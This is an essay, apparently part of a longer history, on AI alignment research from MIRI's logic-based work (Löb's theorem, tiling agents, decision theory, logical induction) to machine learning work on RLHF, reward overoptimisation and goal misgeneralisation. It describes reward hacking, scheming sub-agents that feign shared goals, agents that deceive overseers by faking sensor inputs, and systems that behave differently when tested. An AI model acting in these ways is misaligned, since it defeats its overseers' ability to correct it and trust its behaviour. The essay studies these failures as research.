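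People who work on AIXI also remain interested in MIRI's agenda, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites it. But the Google work is more useful for telling the possible causes apart. Reflective oracles became available in 2015, and Google's researchers took them up about ten years later, when they had agents that interact with other agents and wanted a theory of how those agents should learn. New systems and the practical questions they raised explain that timing better than the mathematics does. If a lack of mathematics had been holding back the study of embedded agents, interest outside MIRI's circle should have grown soon after 2015.

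## Logic and decision theory: agents that reason about themselves

AIXI never has to reason about anything as capable as itself, because it stands outside its world and every program it considers is weaker than it is. MIRI's 2014 agenda also covered agents that might rewrite their own code, build successors or meet copies of themselves. MIRI's researchers first modelled such agents as theorem provers, which act only when they can prove that an action meets some condition. Within a few years, they and others in the same tradition were replacing proof with probability and learning. That change helps show which of their problems came from the use of formal logic and which would have come up anyway.

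### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Write □P for "Peano arithmetic can prove P". One might expect Peano arithmetic to vouch for its own proofs, by proving "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P

Here PA ⊢ means "Peano arithmetic proves". If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that arithmetic is consistent. Therefore, if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

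The proof uses a self-referential sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "S is provable", since one can check the proof mechanically. Together these give a proof of P. This reasoning works inside Peano arithmetic (PA), so PA proves □S → □P. If PA also proves □P → P, it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, and therefore also □S, and P follows.

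In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can easily prove that if the successor does b, then PA proves "b is safe". But to conclude that b is safe, it also needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe), which by Löb's theorem it can prove only if it can already prove that b is safe.

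The agent would therefore have to check each of its successor's possible actions in advance. That defeats the purpose because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a successor whose every action the agent could work out beforehand would be no smarter than the agent. Adding the missing principle to its own system as an axiom is worse, since the system could then prove every action safe. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an early response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its current reasoning.

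A stronger proof system can justify trust in a weaker one, so the agent could give its successor a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an infinite line can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a weaker requirement, under which the agent would prove only that its successor will demand the same proofs and pass on the same rule. The reader conceded that such agents could never improve their logic.

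### Programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem can also produce trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that play this game once, after reading each other's source code.

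Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but its cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the program defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

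Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks equally consistent. To see why, let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof in PA, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so each program finds the proof and cooperates.

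The agent building a successor needed □P → P for every action the successor might take, but had no way to prove it. FairBot needs it for only one statement, and its own rule supplies it.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their rules give □A → B and □B → A, so if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". The programs can be written in different languages and, in some cases, use different proof systems. FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. PrudentBot, a refinement, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

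Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, so this kind of cooperation does not require unlimited computing power. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, as an example of a stable pair of programs.

Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a tournament test of a program called εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 0.1 and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts ten levels on average and ends in cooperation, which every level above then copies. Simulation suits trained networks better than proof does, because a network's code is mostly a long list of numbers that another program can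 run, even though proving anything useful about them is hard.

### Newcomb's problem as a design question

Barasz and colleagues were partly inspired by philosophical work on Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this problem to argue for a new theory of choice. In the problem, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and she leaves before the agent chooses.

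Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent should take one. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever they are, so the agent should take both.

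Evidential decision theory gives worse advice in another case, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though refraining cannot prevent the cancer.

An agent using functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on that function, which she has modeled accurately. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not depend on the function. It also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin, since both compute the same function.

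The standard defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the predictor rewards irrational people, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. This defence is less reassuring to a programmer, who chooses the agent's decision rule before the prediction is made. An agent that follows causal decision theory would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory pay once the threat arrives, which makes them good targets. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses if refusing costs less on average than paying. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment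 from such agents 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If she were wrong more than 0.1% of the time, the agent would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it reached its decision. They know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better, but they have no formal definition of fairness. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated direct competition between the theory and its rivals and argued that functional decision theory does well on a wider range of games. But the simulation measures payoffs, and defenders of causal decision theory already deny that payoffs in these problems are the test of rationality.

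None of this requires a theorem prover. Companies run many copies of the same language model at once, and anyone with a copy can predict fairly well how the others will respond to a given input. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues studied at Google learn from data, and they also come to expect similar agents to act as they do. Soares and Fallenstein had asked what counts as a copy if the other program is written in a different language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. That question is more practical for trained models, whose outputs usually involve some randomness. But nobody writes a decision rule into a language model, so the design question becomes partly about what training produces.

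Functional decision theory also relies on imagining that a fixed function gives a different output, an idea nobody has made precise. Such a function has only one output for a given input, so imagining another means reasoning about a logical impossibility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this reasoning can fail badly. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about how much each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

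Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem, P. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

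Only a theorem prover can fail in exactly this way, but agents that don't rely on proofs have related problems. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has to divide zero by zero if it calculates the value of taking the $10 by ordinary conditional probability. A learning agent that wrongly expects an action to go badly may never try it and so never discover the mistake, much as a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI. Occasional random exploration can correct the learning agent's mistake, but more reasoning does not help the theorem prover.

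### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability therefore require a reasoner to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

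*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's current probability. A theorem prover slowly produces proofs. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy a share every day. Once the proof appears, each further share brings a profit of 50 cents, so the trader makes an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

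A market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, using a strategy computable in polynomial time (in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days). A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose that "φ or ψ" has a proof, but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10. To prevent unlimited profits from such trades, the prices must come to reflect the logical connection between the two statements.

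Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm works out how the traders would respond to different prices and picks prices at which they can gain almost nothing. This requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, which also prevents paradoxes. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With smooth trading, a stable price exists, and it approaches 50 cents over a series of such statements.

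A logical inductor also has some of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a theorem prover. It learns to expect that no proof in arithmetic up to any given length will yield a contradiction, although it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. It also learns to trust its future beliefs. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 95% or more. The exception is paradoxical statements, about which its future beliefs will be predictably wrong.

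These guarantees hold only in the long run, and no one can compute how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also makes no decisions. Functional decision theory requires a way to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and the algorithm does not settle how to do this. Before 1994, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from that supposition, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that their algorithm would handle it more sensibly.

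### The same problems without the theorem prover

*Embedded Agency* restated much of MIRI's programme without assuming that agents prove things. Demski and Garrabrant replace an agent like AIXI with an imaginary one called Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and much smaller than it. Emmy has to choose without treating the world as a function of her actions, and learn about the world without being able to hold a complete description of it in her head. She also has to trust the agents she builds or turns into, and keep her own parts from working against her.

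Some of the resulting problems are statistical. Anyone who picks basketball players by height alone will find them worse than their heights suggest, because selecting strongly on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. One partial remedy, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the measure is off by c on average across the whole set, it overrates the selected options by at most c/f on average, which is 0.1 when c is 0.001 and f is 1%. A smaller f gives better scores but a weaker guarantee.

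The danger from an agent's parts also depends little on logic. A search over a rich enough set of possibilities may find something that is itself searching for ways to reach a goal. If its goal differs from the one the search was meant to serve, it has a reason to pretend to share the intended goal. Demski and Garrabrant reached this worry by thinking about optimisation in general. The worry is very close to scheming, and it applies directly to trained networks.

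Soares had already written in 2016 that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be logic-based, yet logical counterfactuals and trust in successors stayed on MIRI's list. Researchers may have kept these problems out of habit after the reason for using the old mathematics was gone. But Demski and Garrabrant gave a reason that does not depend on logic: any real agent is part of its world and made of parts it can change. This reason supports some problems on the list better than others. Someone starting from neural networks would probably have arrived at the problem of misaligned parts, but not at the problem of the $5 and $10 bills.

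### Regret bounds and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported (*Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*), took the tradition further towards learning. She published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and updated it in 2023. Its central quantity is regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the agent earned. If the best policy earns 70 over a hundred rounds and the agent earns 62, its regret is 8. A regret bound limits how large this difference can become. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

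*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* distinguishes researchers who start from a particular algorithm from those who first ask what a good algorithm should achieve, and does not place Kosoy in the first group. In this respect she kept MIRI's method while changing its mathematics. A commenter on the post, who appears to be Kosoy, argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the long run, relative to some natural prior. The commenter adds that deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such bounds, but that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how quickly regret falls. If so, the theory covers trained systems in principle, but without the prior, a bound gives little idea of how a particular network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

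Standard Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses to be incomplete. As Kosoy describes it, a model assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions (a set that contains every mixture of its members). The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that partly predict what will follow one recommended action and make no predictions about the results of any other action.

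Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on average, while another pays 0.7 if it is sound and nothing if it is a trap. A Bayesian agent that gives the second machine a 90% chance of being sound expects 0.63 from it and plays it. An infra-Bayesian agent that does not assign a probability to the second machine being sound judges that machine by its worst case, zero, and plays the first.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on problems of this sort. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior reflected this, the two agents behaved almost identically. When the prior was wrong about the risk, the Bayesian agent did worse, and a standard method of exploration hardly helped. But in relatively safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was substantially higher. The title's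 claim therefore holds only for the worst case, and whether the agent's caution is worth the added regret depends on how common traps are.

The change of mathematics also brought this work closer to mainstream machine learning. Kosoy's paper on slot machine problems with imprecise probabilities appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites it alongside standard work on such problems. No field of machine learning was comparably close to MIRI's earlier results on theorem provers.

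### Self-trust in learning systems

Critics of the tiling work objected early on that it studied the wrong kind of system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from moving away from logic towards statistical learning. It also argued that proofs about the outside world rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Soares and Fallenstein had expected the objection that their results were artifacts of formal logic. They replied that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, and that people already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

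*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) clarifies that the obstacle from Löb's argument arises for any kind of belief that meets three conditions: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes everything its logic proves. Adding self-referential sentences and the usual further assumptions, such as that whatever an agent knows is true, produces a contradiction. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic with this flaw. A trained network doesn't meet the conditions, since it can hold two beliefs without ever drawing the obvious conclusion from them. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop it from trusting a successor, but nothing guarantees that the trust is justified.

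Demski and Garrabrant describe another paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future self without reason may put off a task forever because at every step it expects to do the task later. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system train its successor still cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. Work on AI systems that improve themselves continues to refer to the older theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), for example, cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff alongside a test of how well language models fix real software.

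A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for work on tiling agents, would prefer to assume that the top level of the learning algorithm never changes, while the system it trains can become very powerful. Ordinary training meets this assumption as long as people choose the training procedure. The assumption might make useful guarantees easier to prove, but it excludes systems that redesign how they learn.

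A research notebook entry, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, treats the problem as one of prediction. An agent deciding whether to modify itself has to estimate what it will choose afterwards. The entry derives that an error of ε in this estimate adds at most ε to the agent's possible loss. For the agent to become fully reliable, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might consider, including ones it has never tried.

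## Statistics and reinforcement learning: problems framed as training errors

In the summer of 2016, MIRI and a group of researchers working mainly in AI companies and universities each published an agenda that started from machine learning instead of an ideal reasoner. Both agendas treated misalignment largely as a result of problems in training, such as a faulty reward, too little feedback, or data that leave out what matters.

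### Two agendas from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend. It sorts accidents by where the design process fails, and its running example is a robot that cleans offices.

The designer may choose the wrong objective. If a cleaning robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, which is a side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting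 a wet mop in an electrical socket, which is a failure of safe exploration. It may also fail because of distribution shift, applying habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

All five are faults in things that machine learning researchers already adjust, and Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". For scalable oversight, they proposed showing an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if shown its reward in every episode. They also thought people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Side effects and reward hacking had received little study, and they suggested this might be because both arise mostly with complex environments and sophisticated agents, an explanation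 based on the systems available rather than the mathematics.

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least a year. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) then described eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In its July announcement, *New paper*, MIRI said it planned to split its time about equally between this agenda and the older one. The new agenda suited a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from then-current methods, while the older one made no assumptions about when or how it would arrive. In a talk that MIRI (2017) later published, Taylor called it plausible that future general AI would have much in common with present-day machine learning systems.

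### What changed between MIRI's two lists

MIRI's two lists are useful to compare because the institute and its long-term concerns stayed the same while the assumed technology and mathematics changed. The table below mostly follows a chart in MIRI's announcement.

| Soares and Fallenstein | Taylor and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Distribution shift |
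| Domesticity (having a low impact) | Impact measures | Side effects |
| Ontology identification | Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking |
| Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives | – |
| – | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Operator modelling (loosely related) | Robust human imitation | – |
| – | Conservative concepts | – |
| – | Mild optimization | – |
| Naturalized induction | – | – |
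| Decision theory | – | – |
| Logical uncertainty | – | – |
| Trust in smarter successors | – | – |
| – | – | Safe exploration |

Taylor and colleagues kept four of the older problems but made corrigibility part of a broader one. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and deceive anyone who might interfere, and the researchers wanted a general way to remove those reasons.

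The other four areas were mostly new. Robust human imitation means training a system to do what a trusted person would do if given time to think. Informed oversight deals with work that is hard to judge even for someone cleverer than the system, such as a novel that the system may have plagiarised. Debate between AI systems is a later proposal for a similar difficulty. A system with conservative concepts that had learned "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples would make a fairly average screwdriver rather than a tiny one that is cheaper to produce. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without trying too hard.

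The problems that dropped out all concern how an ideal agent should reason about its world, its choices, mathematics or its successors. They are also the problems that depend most on logic and AIXI.

Some problems that carried over changed a lot when researchers restated them. Domesticity, for example, became a penalty to add to a training objective. Taylor and colleagues noted that a penalty on all effects could lead a system to build someone a house and then keep them out of it, because living there would also change the world.

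In 2014 ontology identification had meant finding diamond inside a Turing machine. Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system to put a sandwich in a room when it learns about the room from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. Their suggestion was to learn a function φ that compresses each state of the world into a few numbers. The system would then score a state S by its closeness to a state G that certainly contains a sandwich:

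U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, then a photograph of a sandwich, with a rock on the scale, should score badly, because moving the camera would expose the trick. But the system might connect its inputs to a simulation of its own, and then nothing it later observed would reveal the deception. Taylor and colleagues proposed making φ change slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have found out that the room had no sandwich, so that state should score badly, and a slowly changing φ would keep the next state's score similarly low. Researchers could test this proposal on a learned model of the world, whereas they had no experiment to run on the diamond version.

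The lists fit the view that beliefs about future AI determined which problems researchers chose. Critch published his version of Löb's theorem for bounded programs the same year he helped write the machine learning agenda, so his work in logic did not keep him from choosing other problems. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that MIRI was still giving half its time to the older agenda, so the new list didn't have to repeat those problems. Taylor and colleagues also credit Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, with seeding many of the initial ideas, especially informed oversight and human imitation, so part of the change may reflect his influence.

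MIRI's standards changed less than its mathematics. Taylor and colleagues still wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They also rejected solutions that would work only until a system became clever enough to get round them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues, 2017) made the first large advance on scalable oversight a year later. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Each comparison takes three to five seconds. The agent learns from these choices, without access to the task's real reward.

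A neural network, the reward model, assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip. If these rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the model's probability that the person prefers the clip with R₁ is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952, and chess ratings use a similar idea. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is about 0.73. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chooses the clip with the higher predicted reward and 1.31 if they choose the other. Gradient descent reduces the total loss, so a surprising choice shifts the predictions more than an expected one. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour. People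 sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random.

The agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots from human feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time, even though it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that task.

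A lack of mathematics can't explain why this came only in 2017. The formula was 65 years old, and by 2012 several groups had trained agents on human comparisons or ratings in simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues said their key contribution was scaling the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, which was only a few years old.

The approach has since become standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls it a central framework for aligning language models. Developers can now replace the person with another language model, which is much cheaper. For mathematics and code, they can instead use a program that checks the answer.

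Liu and colleagues are statisticians writing for other statisticians who might enter the field. They translate the field's terms into statistical ones, describing a prompt as a covariate and a penalty for moving too far from the original model as regularisation. The open problems they list are ones statisticians already know how to state, such as which comparisons to collect and how uncertain the estimated reward is. A toolkit could affect who joins a field in this way, though a survey alone doesn't show that anyone joined because of it.

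The standard formula also assumes that a single reward lies behind everyone's answers, so disagreement between people first appears as noise. Liu and colleagues object that the harder question, which better data would not settle, is whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group, or one for each person.

### How far to optimise a learned reward

A learned reward is only an estimate, and an agent trained to maximise it can exploit its errors. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, already reported cases of this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows with more optimisation.

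Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n takes the system further from its original behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance by comparing the probabilities that the original and the optimised system give to the same responses. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is its square root, the gold reward follows

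R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.1. The gold reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 it is back to zero, where it started, although the proxy's score may still be rising.

These values of α and β only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion responses to each prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different law, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

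Selecting for a measure's errors, as in Demski and Garrabrant's basketball example, explains only part of Gao and colleagues' result. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the proxy's errors must have some other structure.

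Taylor's work at MIRI had led to a similar remedy. In 2015 she proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random among top-scoring actions, and she justified the random choice by assuming the worst possible hidden cost. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the trusted distribution it draws on. Both approaches make a system safer by limiting how far optimisation moves it from behaviour that people already trust. Taylor's argument gives a guarantee under its assumptions, while Gao's measurements show where the peak lies for particular reward models.

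*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the law's reinforcement learning version also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the rise and fall of true reward as a central practical concern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed something that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the amount of data changes the curve. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

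√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation can't extract anything further from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

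Gao and colleagues reversed MIRI's order of work by measuring first, in the hope that the results would help someone build a theory. A theory that accounts for the data followed four years later. But in both sets of experiments the "true" reward is another model's score, which the experimenters can look up at any time. The curves therefore describe how optimisation goes wrong when a correct answer exists and somebody has access to it. Liu and colleagues still consider the general problem open. Optimising against the reward model changes which responses the system produces, so a reward model that is accurate on its training data may be unreliable on the responses that matter. Averaging several reward models, or subtracting a penalty where the estimate is uncertain, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

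### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test and found that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13%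 of levels, hardly better than a baseline agent's 55.50%, so it probably got most of its coins in passing.

Two further experiments did not depend on position. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another maze, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time because the spare keys were useless.

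More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and also reported that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find it anywhere. But to add the right variety, a designer must already know which features happen to coincide in the training data.

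The toolkit seems to have hidden a distinction here. Error on new data is a single number, and an agent that runs skilfully past the coin gets the same score as one that falls into the first pit. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues had to add to the usual mathematics a comparison of two explanations of an agent's behaviour, that it is pursuing some reward and that it is executing some fixed policy. Each explanation is a weighted sum over many possibilities, as in Solomonoff's method. If test reward is low and the goal-directed explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

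The timing supports a different explanation. Soares and Fallenstein had described something similar seven years earlier, in 2014, with their agent that builds smiling animatronic figures. But goal misgeneralisation requires an agent whose skills survive a change of environment, and agents trained on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of actions and fail in new levels. The games that Langosco and colleagues adapted, which generate new levels automatically to prevent this, date from 2019, about two years before their paper.

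*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests with a training objective that minimises the worst-case regret. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the two goals, but levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them, so what the agent learns depends on how much weight training gives to the informative levels. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation to language models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task.

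Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built an extreme example of such a failure. They taught a small language model to answer either as "Alice", who correctly answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A selected Alice, so accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The label is artificial, but real training tasks also differ from real use in ways that a capable model may notice.

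If two programs fit the data equally well, Solomonoff induction keeps the ratio between their weights constant, however much data arrives. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the ratio between two equally rewarded policies instead keeps growing in favour of the one that started ahead. An accidental difference at the start can therefore determine how a system behaves in cases the reward never covered. The mathematics of Solomonoff induction would give researchers no reason to look for this problem.

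### When testing and use differ

Suppose a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. A statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this holds only if later use resembles the tests and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

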